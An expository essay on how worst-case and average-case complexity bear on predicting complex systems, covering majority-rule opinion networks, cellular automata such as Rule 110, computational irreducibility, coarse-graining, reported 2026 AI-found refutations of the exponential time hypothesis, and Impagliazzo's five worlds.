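# Worst-Case Hardness and Typical-Case Behavior in Predicting Complex Systems

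## Prediction as a computational problem

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory any method needs to solve a problem. Applied to forecasting, it measures the work needed to determine a system's later behavior from its rules and present state. For many systems of interacting parts, including magnets, gene networks and games, theorems show that in the worst case this work grows so fast with the size of the system that no computer could finish. Yet forecasters predict many systems of these same kinds without much trouble. Both can be true because a worst-case theorem doesn't establish how common the hard cases are, and forecasters often need a far simpler quantity than the one in the theorem. Anyone who argues from such theorems to real markets, ecosystems or populations of AI agents has to address both points.

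### One system, three questions

Each of n agents holds opinion A or opinion B. Some pairs of agents are neighbors, and each such pair has a positive weight that measures how strongly the two influence each other. Opinions change in discrete time steps by a deterministic rule. At each step, all agents update simultaneously, each adopting the opinion with the larger total weight among its neighbors, or keeping its own if there is a tie.

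"Predict this system" could then mean at least three things:

1. The full state: which opinion does each agent hold at step T?
2. The settling time: after how many steps does the network begin to repeat itself?
3. The final share: what fraction of the agents hold A once the network has settled?

Each question concerns a different observable, meaning the quantity one wants to predict. A "settled" network may still alternate between two states. For example, two neighbors with no other contacts, one holding A and the other B, will swap opinions forever. If the weights are mutual, the network always ends up either in a fixed state or alternating between two states, by a theorem of Goles and Olivos that Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson (2026) use in *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete*. If it alternates, the final share is defined as the average over the two states.

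Anyone who can answer the first question for every T can answer the other two. There are only 2^n joint states, so the network must start repeating within 2^n steps. It has settled by step T if its states at T and T + 2 match, so a binary search finds the settling time with about n such tests. Counting the A's in the states at steps 2^n and 2^n + 1 gives the final share.

The converse fails, at least for a forecaster who can tolerate a small error. Suppose that 1,000 agents out of a million form a cluster with intricate internal links, while the other 999,000 all hold A and have no contact with the cluster. No calculation is needed to see that the final share of A lies between 99.9% and 100%, but the full state and the settling time still depend on what happens inside the cluster.

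### Instances, running time and reductions

An instance is one specific input, consisting of a network with its weights and starting opinions, plus T and anything else the question includes. A problem is the collection of all instances, and an algorithm is one fixed procedure that must handle every one of them. Input size is the number of bits needed to write the instance down. For 1,000 agents who are all neighbors of one another, with ten bits per weight, the weights take about five million bits and the opinions another thousand, while setting T to one trillion adds only 40 bits.

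An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. In exponential time, the number of steps grows like 2^s, where s is the input size. When s = 100, s^2 is 10,000 and 2^s is about 10^30. Complexity theorists treat "polynomial" as a rough synonym for "feasible".

By this standard, running the network step by step is not always feasible, since 40 bits can specify a trillion steps. When all weights are equal, however, the network settles within a number of steps at most proportional to n², after which its state depends only on whether T is odd or even. All three questions can then be answered in polynomial time.

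Theorists compare problems using reductions. *Average-case computational complexity*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, describes the standard form, which converts each instance of one yes-or-no problem into an instance of another with the same answer. The conversion must be easier than either problem, so a fast algorithm for the second problem yields a fast one for the first. The halving trick above is a looser kind of reduction because it calls the solver many times. A problem is complete for a class, and therefore among the hardest in it, if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it.

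Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson built such a reduction for the running example, with equal weights, on a square grid whose edges wrap around. They converted each logical circuit of AND and OR gates into a starting pattern of opinions in which narrow channels of cells act as wires. A signal travels one cell per step, and its timing encodes its value. A "true" signal switches a cell on at a scheduled step, and a "false" signal does so two steps later. The hard part was getting two signals to cross in the plane under a rule that pulls neighbors toward agreement, and the timing code made this possible. The state of one chosen cell at one chosen step gives the circuit's output, so predicting that cell is enough to evaluate the circuit. Cristopher Moore had proved the same result in three dimensions in 1997 and conjectured that prediction was easier on the flat grid.

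### Five classes of prediction problem

- P-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable in polynomial time, and splitting the work among many processors probably cannot speed them up dramatically. Example: will a given agent on the grid hold A at step T?
- NP-complete problems are the hardest of those where a short hint lets anyone check a "yes" in polynomial time. Example: if agents on a three-dimensional grid update one at a time, can some order of updates make a given agent switch? The order is the hint.
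- PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. Example: in a network where each agent follows its own arbitrary rule, will a given state ever occur?
- PLS (polynomial local search) covers the search for a state that no single small change improves, where checking and improving a candidate are both easy. Example: find a state in which no agent wants to switch, when some agents prefer to differ from their neighbors.
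- PPAD covers searches for a solution that must exist because a certain path, possibly of exponential length, has to end somewhere. Example: forecast that two competitors will play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of possibly randomized strategies from which neither gains by deviating alone, and then compute one.

Small changes to the question or the rule can move a problem from one class to another. The NP-complete example above becomes easy on a flat grid, where Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson report a fast parallel algorithm. The order in which agents update can matter even more. *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (Goles, Montealegre and colleagues, 2015) examines whether a given agent in an equal-weight majority network ever switches to the active opinion. The problem is P-complete when all agents update together or strictly one by one. It becomes PSPACE-complete when agents update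 in groups, one group after another, even if every group has a small fixed size. Updating in groups makes it possible to build clocks out of majority agents, and these clocks can repeatedly feed a circuit's output back in as its next input for a very long time.

Finding some resting state is a different problem from finding the one the network will reach. In the running example, everyone holding A is a resting state, so the search is trivial. *Most Permissive Semantics of Boolean Networks* (2018) proves that deciding whether any resting state exists is NP-complete when agents may follow arbitrary rules. Weighted networks with mutual influence always have a resting state, but *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) describes finding one as PLS-complete, even if all weights are negative, so that every agent prefers to disagree with its neighbors. Agents in such networks do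 come to rest if they switch one at a time, but *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023) notes that on some networks this takes exponentially many switches.

Even a system that always comes to rest can be hard to predict. *Intrinsic Simulations and Universality in Automata Networks* (2022) presents a family of networks that always end in a fixed state but whose prediction is PSPACE-complete. The transient, meaning the steps before the network begins to repeat, can be extremely long. Limiting the lengths of both the transient and the final cycle rules out this level of hardness. Sparse networks can also be hard to predict. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Synchronous Dynamical Systems* (2023) shows that deciding whether a network settles is PSPACE-complete even when each agent is influenced by at most three others.

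The reductions behind these labels are theorems, but the step from "complete" to "has no fast algorithm" rests on conjectures. The best known is P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that most computer scientists believe it. It was still open on December 3, 2026, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow added that even if P ≠ NP, software could still work fine on the problems people care about.

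In October 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions, needs time 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm does not carry over to NP problems in general and gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm does not help at any size that occurs in practice. The hypothesis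 and its refutation are both claims about growth as the input size tends to infinity, and a forecaster may learn nothing from them about the system at hand.

### Four ways for a prediction to fail

A forecasting problem is intractable when a correct algorithm exists but takes too long to run. Three other obstacles to forecasting are also often called "unpredictability", and they require different remedies.

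Undecidability is more severe, because no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, however long it runs. It requires unlimited memory, such as an infinite grid. A finite network with definite rules can always, in principle, be predicted by simulating it until it repeats. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson cite earlier proofs that certain majority rules on the flat grid, in which some neighbors count negatively, can imitate any Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited storage. Some questions about such a grid's future are therefore undecidable, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops (the halting problem). Fluids are another candidate, since a continuous flow has infinitely many degrees of freedom. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes work on universal computation in forced Navier–Stokes flows.

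Sensitivity to unknown initial conditions can ruin a forecast even when the forecast is easy to compute. Suppose the agents in the running example stand in a line, each gives more weight to its left neighbor than to its right, and the leftmost never changes its opinion. Opinions then move one place to the right per step, and after n − 1 steps every agent holds the leftmost agent's initial opinion. The final share is therefore either 0% or 100%, and if the survey of initial opinions records the leftmost agent's opinion incorrectly, the forecast will give the wrong one.

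Missing information is a lack of data that no calculation can replace. Suppose a pollster knows that 60 of 100 agents hold A, but does not know who influences whom. If everyone counts everyone else equally, all hold A after one step. If the agents stand in the line just described with a B at the left end, all end up with B, so the same poll is compatible with opposite outcomes. Knowing something about the structure can sometimes make up for the missing data. Roughgarden (2018), in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, gives the example of recovering a signal of n numbers from fewer than n linear measurements. Infinitely many signals fit the measurements, so recovery is impossible in general. But if all but k of the numbers are zero and the measurements meet suitable conditions, only modestly more than k measurements are needed, and the recovery is fast.

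Faster computers help against intractability alone. Better data help against sensitivity and missing information, and nothing helps against undecidability except a narrower question.

### What "hard" ranges over

Say that an algorithm fails on an instance if it gives a wrong answer or runs too long. Three claims that sound alike then come out quite differently:

- Hard in the worst case: for every efficient algorithm M, and for every large size s, there is an instance x of size s on which M fails.
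- Hard on average: for every efficient algorithm M, and for every large size s, M fails with non-negligible probability on an instance drawn from a stated distribution D.
- Hard for this system: there is one instance x, the system at hand, on which every efficient algorithm M fails.

In a worst-case hardness claim, the bad instance can depend on the algorithm, so different algorithms may have different bad instances. If P ≠ NP, bad instances exist at infinitely many sizes, but not necessarily at every large size. Roughgarden calls this way of choosing instances the "Murphy's Law" model of data, in which an adversary looks at the algorithm and then picks the input. Few systems outside cryptography have such an adversary.

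The average-case claim means little without a specified distribution D. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes a "universal" distribution under which every algorithm's average case is as bad as its worst case, up to a constant factor. No algorithm can generate instances from that distribution, so we should not expect to encounter it in practice.

Taken literally, the claim that a particular system is computationally hard to predict is false for any finite system and any yes-or-no question. Either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer immediately, although nobody knows which. The claim becomes meaningful only if something varies, such as the starting opinions or the horizon T, and it is then a worst-case or average-case claim about a family of instances. The same point applies to computational irreducibility, the claim that no method finds a system's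 later state substantially faster than running it step by step. Applying a worst-case theorem to a particular system therefore requires assuming that the system resembles the instances that make the theorem true.

A small example shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose an algorithm needs 2^50 steps on one instance in 2^50, and 100 steps on all the others. At a billion steps per second, the hard instance takes 13 days and an ordinary one takes a tenth of a microsecond. A forecaster who drew a million instances at random every second would take about 36 years, on average, to draw the hard one. The mean running time is about 101 steps, because the hard instance adds only 2^50/2^50 = 1 step to the average.

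So the mean looks harmless, but it is fragile. Suppose that a different kind of machine needs the square of the number of steps, which complexity theorists regard as a tolerable slowdown:

| Measure | Original steps | Squared steps |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 2^50 (about 10^15) | 2^100 (about 10^30) |
| Mean | about 101 | about 2^50 |
| Typical case | 100 | 10,000 |

The typical case, which has probability 1 − 2^−50, is still easy after the running time is squared, but a single extremely rare instance raises the mean from about a hundred to a million billion. Leonid Levin's definition of "polynomial on average" therefore takes a root of the running time before averaging it.

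## Worst-case hardness and computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram introduced computational irreducibility in a 1985 paper, *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*. He argued that many physical processes are computations as powerful as any computer that could predict them. If so, the quickest way to learn the state of such a process at step t is to carry out all t steps. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram based this on a broader conjecture, the principle of computational equivalence, under which almost all processes that aren't obviously simple have the same computational power.

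Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1 and all update at the same time. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbors. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Finding one cell's value at step t by simulating each step takes t² cell updates.

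Some rules allow a shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbors differ and 0 if they match. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 exactly when the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right differ, so one comparison replaces about a million updates. Wolfram conjectured that Rule 30, whose output looks random, has no such shortcut. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling one version of this conjecture, that finding the nth value in the central column, starting from a single 1, takes at least about n operations.

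"No shortcut" is hard to define. A program can precompute what happens to every short block of cells, then use each lookup to advance several cells by several steps. This saves some time on every rule, but it would be odd to call every rule reducible for that reason. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a stricter definition in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2013). They call a process irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for all n, must pass through something close to each earlier state. "Close" means that a short extra calculation recovers the earlier state from the program's intermediate results. They proved that no program can reach the nth state of such a process faster than an efficient simulation. Showing that a particular automaton fits the definition requires ruling out every program that might skip the earlier states, and complexity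 theorists can rarely prove anything of that kind.

### Universality and chaos are different properties

A system is universal if, given a suitable starting state, it can carry out any computation. Universality guarantees that some starting states are hard to predict, but others can be trivial to predict. For example, Rule 110 is universal, but a row of zeros stays a row of zeros under it.

A system doesn't have to be universal to resist shortcuts. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed a "time-lock puzzle" that repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by N, the product of two large secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can skip a trillion squarings with a few thousand multiplications, but the designers assumed that anyone else has to do the squarings one after another. Whether a process looks irreducible can therefore depend on what the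 forecaster knows, and a long failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists.

Chaos is sensitivity to small errors in the starting state. Under Rule 90, the effect of changing one cell spreads outward by one cell per step in each direction, yet the shortcut still works. A digital computer's circuits, by contrast, damp small voltage errors, but the computer may be running a calculation that nobody knows how to shorten. Chaos makes forecasts from imperfect measurements less accurate, while irreducibility, where it holds, would slow down even a forecaster with perfect data.

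### What the hardness of Rule 110 proves

Under Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbor is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 only if both its neighbors are 1. Matthew Cook published a proof that the rule is universal in 2004. Small patterns called gliders travel across a repeating background and collide, and Cook arranged the collisions to simulate a simple string-rewriting machine. But the known ways of running ordinary programs on that machine were exponentially slow, so a program of modest length might have needed an enormous number of Rule 110 steps.

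Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed this slowdown in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006). They showed how to encode any polynomial-time computation in a starting row of polynomial length, so that the answer appears at a known cell after a polynomial number of steps. Predicting a given cell at step t is therefore P-complete if input size is measured by t itself rather than by its number of digits, which makes a dramatic parallel speed-up unlikely.

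The theorem is much weaker than irreducibility. It does not rule out a method that needs t^1.1 operations instead of t², or a parallel machine that finishes in √t rounds. Wolfram's claim would rule out at least the parallel machine.

The theorem also concerns engineered starting rows. Such starting states do occur, since every programmed computer has one, but a random row is very unlikely to contain the patterns that Cook's construction needs. Its gliders must be exactly spaced, because one that arrives out of phase collides differently and spoils the calculation. A particular pattern of 1,000 cells appears at a given place in a random row with probability 2^−1000. A proof that random starting rows are hard to predict would need a different argument.

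### Coarse-graining

Suppose Rule 110 or Rule 30 really is irreducible. A forecaster may still be able to predict a simplified description of it. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this idea in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004) and in a longer paper of 2006. Their method is as follows:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection, which labels each possible block 0 or 1.
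3. Run the original rule for N steps, and read off the new labels.
4. Check whether each new label depends only on the old labels of the block and its two neighboring blocks. If it does, the labels follow an elementary rule of their own, and one can forget the cells underneath.

In Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes 1 if its neighborhood is 111, 100 or 001, and the resulting patterns look random. We can group the cells into blocks of three, labeling 111 as 1 and everything else as 0. Three adjacent 1s can arise only from five adjacent 1s one step earlier, so after three steps a block is 111 exactly when it and both its neighboring blocks were 111 at the start. The labels therefore follow Rule 128, under which a 1 survives only between two other 1s, and their future is easy to predict. Each run of 1s loses one label from each end every three steps until none are left.

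Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules using blocks of at most four cells. Rule 30 was among the 16 exceptions, but this may only reflect the limits of the search, since the number of ways to label blocks grows from 65,536 for blocks of four to more than four billion for blocks of five. In the 2006 paper, they argued that the chance of finding a coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks grow. At least one of the automata they coarse-grained is universal, so an automaton can have a predictable coarse description even when its fine detail is undecidable.

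One objection is that forecasters can't choose which quantities the coarse description preserves. With Rule 146, the labels record only where the solid blocks are. In a random starting row, one block in eight is solid. That share falls to one in 512 after three steps and one in 32,768 after six. The coarse forecast soon becomes "all zeros", while the underlying cells continue to form an irregular pattern, so the forecast is almost useless for estimating the share of 1s among them.

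If a coarse description of a universal rule has a long-run future that is always decidable, it must omit some information about the original system. Suppose a Rule 110 starting row encodes a program that emits a particular glider when it finishes. If such a description recorded whether the glider ever appears, it could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that a system can be irreducible in detail but predictable at a coarser level. Whether irreducibility matters for a given forecast depends on the quantity being forecast.

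### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

The hardness result for Rule 110 concerns whether parallel computing can speed up prediction. P ≠ NP would still permit running times such as n^(log n), so theorists needed a stronger assumption to argue that NP-complete forecasting problems take exponential time. They usually assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a 2^(cn) lower bound for 3-SAT that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999. Reductions extended this bound to other problems. If a reduction turned formulas of size s into networks of about s agents, forecasting n agents took time exponential in n under ETH. If it needed s² agents, the bound dropped to 2^(c√n).

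Two AI systems refuted ETH independently in October 2026. OpenAI announced its proof on October 26. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on October 16 without human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For k-SAT, in which each condition involves at most k variables, the new running time for any fixed k is

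(n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

where m is the number of conditions. The algorithms even count the solutions. The exponent is eventually smaller than cn for every c > 0, which contradicts ETH. It also contradicts the strong exponential time hypothesis, which held that for large k nothing much faster than 2^n is possible.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of OpenAI's algorithm with an example small enough to do by hand. It has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. If the rules had no switch in common, one could count the settings for each separately and multiply, but they share switch 2. The method therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The count, extended to blends, becomes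 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two separate parts and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, and following the line back to T = 0 gives the true count of 5. The full algorithm does this with a higher-degree polynomial, which it reconstructs from several values of T at which a large puzzle nearly splits. Most of the difficulty is in computing the slopes efficiently, because they mix the separate parts again.

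The new running time is still far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity that a 3-SAT algorithm would speed up every NP problem only if its exponent grew more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.01. The new exponent is almost proportional to n. The best traveling salesman algorithms still take about 2^n steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set among the problems the speed-up does extend to, but no similar speed-up is known for several problems whose solutions must be connected. A natural encoding of connectivity uses about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the gain.

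Many lower bounds derived from ETH need only small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), where L is the input length and ε is any positive constant. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis because they do not reduce the exponent from L to a fixed smaller power of L. ETH implied that no algorithm could find a round trip through every point of a planar network of n points in time 2^(o(√n)), and the older hypothesis still rules out time 2^(n^0.49). Arguments that used ETH to show that a system is hard to predict relied on a false premise, but their conclusions may well be true.

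For practical forecasting the refutation changes nothing. Suppose the hidden constant in the exponent were just 1, with natural logarithms. For a million variables, the bound would be about 2^706,000 steps. Older randomized algorithms need about 1.307^n steps, or 2^386,000, and the new bound would overtake theirs only at around 10^79 variables. The constants that researchers have actually extracted are much worse:

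| Algorithm | Inputs | No gain below |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text (Szeider) | All | 2^(10^10) variables |
| OpenAI, appendix (Szeider) | All | 2^131071 variables and clauses |
| Anthropic, original | One clause per variable | 2^33858 clauses |
| Anthropic, improved | One clause per variable | 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic, improved | All 3-SAT formulas | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

Szeider's figures mark where OpenAI's algorithms stop being plain exhaustive search. The figures for Anthropic's algorithm come from *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) and mark where the algorithm's main proved bound overtakes the best earlier methods. The last figure is an estimate. Majdoddin also gives a reason to doubt that further tuning will close the gap: no algorithm in a broad family that includes Anthropic's can beat those methods on general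 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, whatever its constants.

Simpler proofs appeared quickly. In October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted versions written for clarity rather than the best bound. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. These proofs make the refutation easier to understand, but they do not make it apply at practical input sizes.

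### Limits on approximate answers

Computing even an approximate forecast can be intractable in the worst case. The strongest general result of this kind is the Unique Games theorem, which OpenAI proved in 2026.

In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that fixing one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, an algorithm can easily solve the game by guessing a value for one variable, following the constraints to all the others, and trying another guess if there is a conflict. *unique games a three act play* (2010) explains that this method fails once a few constraints have to be violated. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard even to distinguish games in which 99% of the constraints can hold from games in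 which at most 1% can. The proof converts any 3-SAT formula into a unique game. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, some assignment satisfies at least a 1 − ε fraction of the constraints if the formula is satisfiable, and no assignment satisfies more than a δ fraction otherwise. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the Lean proof covers this full statement.

In Max-Cut, for example, we can imagine that every agent prefers to disagree with its neighbors, and we want to split the agents into A's and B's so that as many neighboring pairs as possible disagree. If we toss a coin for each agent, half of all neighboring pairs disagree on average. An algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson places the agents as points on a high-dimensional sphere, with neighbors as far apart as possible, and then cuts the sphere in two with a random plane through its center. On average, this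 achieves at least 0.878 times the maximum possible number of disagreements.

Until 2026, there was a gap between the ratio this algorithm achieves and the lowest ratio above which approximation was known to be NP-hard. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) gives the latter as 16/17, or about 0.941. Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and O'Donnell had shown that Khot's conjecture would lower it to the ratio Goemans and Williamson achieved. That conjecture is now a theorem, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* also contains a direct proof for Max-Cut that does not use unique games. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 880 disagreements on every network where 1,000 are possible.

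The theorem applies to a whole range of optimization problems besides Max-Cut. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that for these problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, the technique behind the Goemans–Williamson algorithm. In one recent application, *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when clauses can have any length, no efficient algorithm can always satisfy 7/8 of the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied.

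Even so, 0.878 is a guarantee for the least favorable networks. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that if some split makes a share 1 − ε of all pairs disagree, the same algorithm achieves about 1 − (2/π)√ε, or 93.6% of the pairs when ε = 1%. The theorem also concerns the best possible split. Contrarian agents who switch one at a time may stop at a worse one, so predicting where they stop is a different problem. The networks on which approximation is provably hard are built by a reduction from 3-SAT formulas, and the proof does not establish how well efficient algorithms do on networks that arise in other ways.

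## Average-case hardness

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often hard instances occur. To define that frequency precisely, complexity theorists attach a probability distribution to the problem. A distributional problem is a pair (L, D), where L is a yes-or-no question and D gives the probability of each instance of each size n. In the network of agents holding A or B, L might be "Does agent 1 hold A at step T?" Under D, each pair of agents might be linked with probability 1/2 and each starting opinion chosen by a coin toss. Changing D creates a new problem, which may be much easier or much harder.

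### What "efficient on average" should mean

The obvious definition requires the expected running time to be polynomial in n. This is flawed because squaring the running time can greatly increase the mean while nearly every instance stays easy, as the earlier example of one slow instance in 2^50 showed. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) gives a version of the example that covers every n. An algorithm takes about n² steps on all but 2^(n/2) of the 2^n inputs of length n, and 2^(n/2) steps on the rest. The slow inputs add only 2^(n/2) × 2^(n/2) / 2^n = 1 step to the mean. If a second algorithm always takes the square of that time, the slow inputs add 2^(n/2) × 2^n / 2^n = 2^(n/2) steps, so its expected running time is exponential.

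Median running time is too weak a test of efficiency. An algorithm that takes n² steps on two-thirds of inputs and 2^n steps on the rest has a polynomial median, but few people would call it efficient.

Leonid Levin's 1986 definition classifies both examples correctly. An algorithm with running time t is polynomial on average if, for some constant ε > 0, the mean of t^ε grows no faster than n. For the squared algorithm with ε = 1/4, ordinary inputs contribute about n to the mean, and slow inputs contribute 2^(n/4) × 2^(−n/2), which vanishes as n grows. The algorithm with the low median running time fails for every ε, because the third of inputs on which it is slow contributes 2^(εn)/3 to the mean.

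Equivalently, the probability of needing T steps or more is at most p(n)/T^ε, for some polynomial p. If p(n) = n and ε = 1/2, then for n = 1,000 a limit of 10^10 steps leaves at most 1% of instances unfinished, and a limit of 10^12 leaves at most 0.1%. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, interprets this as a contest between a problem poser and a solver. A poser who samples at random needs time polynomially related to T to find an instance that takes the solver T steps, so the poser gains at most a polynomial advantage.

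### Wrong answers and missing answers

An algorithm that runs out of time can report failure or output an answer that may be wrong. Levin's definition describes algorithms of the first kind. For any δ > 0, such an algorithm has a version that runs in time polynomial in n/δ, reports failure on at most a fraction δ of instances, and never gives a wrong answer. Bogdanov and Trevisan call this an errorless heuristic. An ordinary heuristic may give wrong answers on up to a fraction δ of instances, without indicating which ones are wrong.

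The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose one random network in a thousand ends up with nearly everyone holding B. A program that always prints "no" when asked whether this will happen is right for 99.9% of networks. An errorless algorithm may also fail on 0.1% of networks, but it can't print "no" until it has ruled the event out.

Any errorless algorithm becomes an ordinary heuristic if it guesses whenever it would have declined to answer. Converting a heuristic into an errorless algorithm is harder, and Impagliazzo listed as an open question whether all of NP is easy on average for errorless algorithms if it is for heuristics.

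### The choice of distribution

The difficulty of finding a factor of a large number depends on the distribution D from which the number is drawn. If D is uniform, trying the 25 primes below 100 succeeds about 88% of the time. If the number is instead the product of two random 1,024-bit primes, no published method can find the factors in a feasible time on existing computers.

A result for one distribution can be applied to another only if the two are known to be close enough. Suppose an algorithm fails on one instance in a million under D, and no instance is more than 1,000 times as likely in practice as under D. The algorithm then fails on at most one instance in a thousand in practice. Hardness transfers under the reverse condition. If every efficient algorithm fails on 10% of instances under D, and every instance is at least a tenth as likely in practice as under D, then every efficient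 algorithm fails on at least 1% of instances in practice.

Theorists usually consider only samplable distributions, which are those that a polynomial-time program using random bits can draw instances from. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention the argument that any distribution found in nature should be samplable. A computer could presumably simulate whatever process produced a system's starting state.

Without such a restriction, D could be the universal distribution, under which average-case and worst-case complexity coincide. This distribution gives a string a probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose an algorithm fails on at least one instance of size n. A short program can find the first such instance by going through all instances of that size in order and checking the algorithm's answers by brute force. The program needs about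 log n bits to specify n, plus a fixed number for everything else, so the failing instance has a probability of roughly 1/n. An algorithm whose failure probability is below 1/n³ therefore can't fail on any instance once n is large. A forecaster who wants a guarantee for every possible distribution is asking for a worst-case guarantee.

Levin also found a complete problem for the average case, called bounded halting. An instance consists of a program M, a string x and a time limit t, and the question is whether some hint makes M accept x within t steps. An ordinary reduction can convert any NP problem to bounded halting by making M the program that checks hints for that problem. This isn't enough in the average case, because the reduction might map all the common instances to a few strings that a solver gets wrong. Levin therefore required that the reduction produce each instance at most polynomially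 more often than the target distribution does.

Levin met this requirement by compressing the instances. An instance with probability 2^−10 gets a code of about ten bits, and a random string begins with those ten bits with probability 2^−10. M first decompresses the code and then checks the hint. So if an efficient algorithm solves bounded halting on nearly all random inputs, every NP problem is easy on average under any distribution whose cumulative probabilities a computer can calculate efficiently. Impagliazzo and Levin extended this result to all samplable distributions in 1990.

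Few forecasters need to know what random programs do. If at least one NP problem is hard on average under a samplable distribution, then every NP-complete forecasting problem is also hard on average under some samplable distribution, but Bogdanov and Trevisan describe that distribution as very unnatural. The theory establishes little about natural questions under natural distributions, such as random k-SAT.

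### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Nobody knows how hard NP problems are on average. Impagliazzo described five possibilities, which he called "worlds". In each, he imagined a schoolteacher named Professor Grouse trying to stump the young Gauss with problems whose answers are easy to check.

In **Algorithmica**, P = NP, so any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. A forecaster could find the simplest rule that reproduces past data and estimate the probability of an event across exponentially many possible histories. Some PSPACE-complete questions about very long horizons might still be intractable, and the forecaster would still need accurate data.

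In **Heuristica**, hard instances exist, but finding them is intractable. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day. If a quick process produced a system's starting state, forecasting the system would nearly always be feasible. If the process was slow, forecasting might not be feasible, because the solving time in Heuristica may depend on how long the instance took to produce. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as producing it, and each problem is built from the solution to the last. If the first problem takes one hour to produce and two to solve, the second takes three hours to produce and the third nine. Solving the twentieth would take more than two billion hours. A system that has evolved for a long time might be a hard instance of this kind.

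**Pessiland.** Hard instances are easy to generate, but no one can generate them together with their answers. This world has no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Working out the consequences of a known rule could be hard even for typical starting states. But it would be easy to learn an unknown algorithm's behavior by observing examples of its inputs and outputs, because Impagliazzo and Levin gave a method that would do this in average polynomial time.

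In **Minicrypt**, one-way functions exist, so Grouse can pose hard problems and know the answers. One-way functions also make pseudorandom generators possible. A generator might expand a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits, and no efficient forecaster without the seed could guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. A short program and the seed describe the whole sequence, but the forecaster can't find that description.

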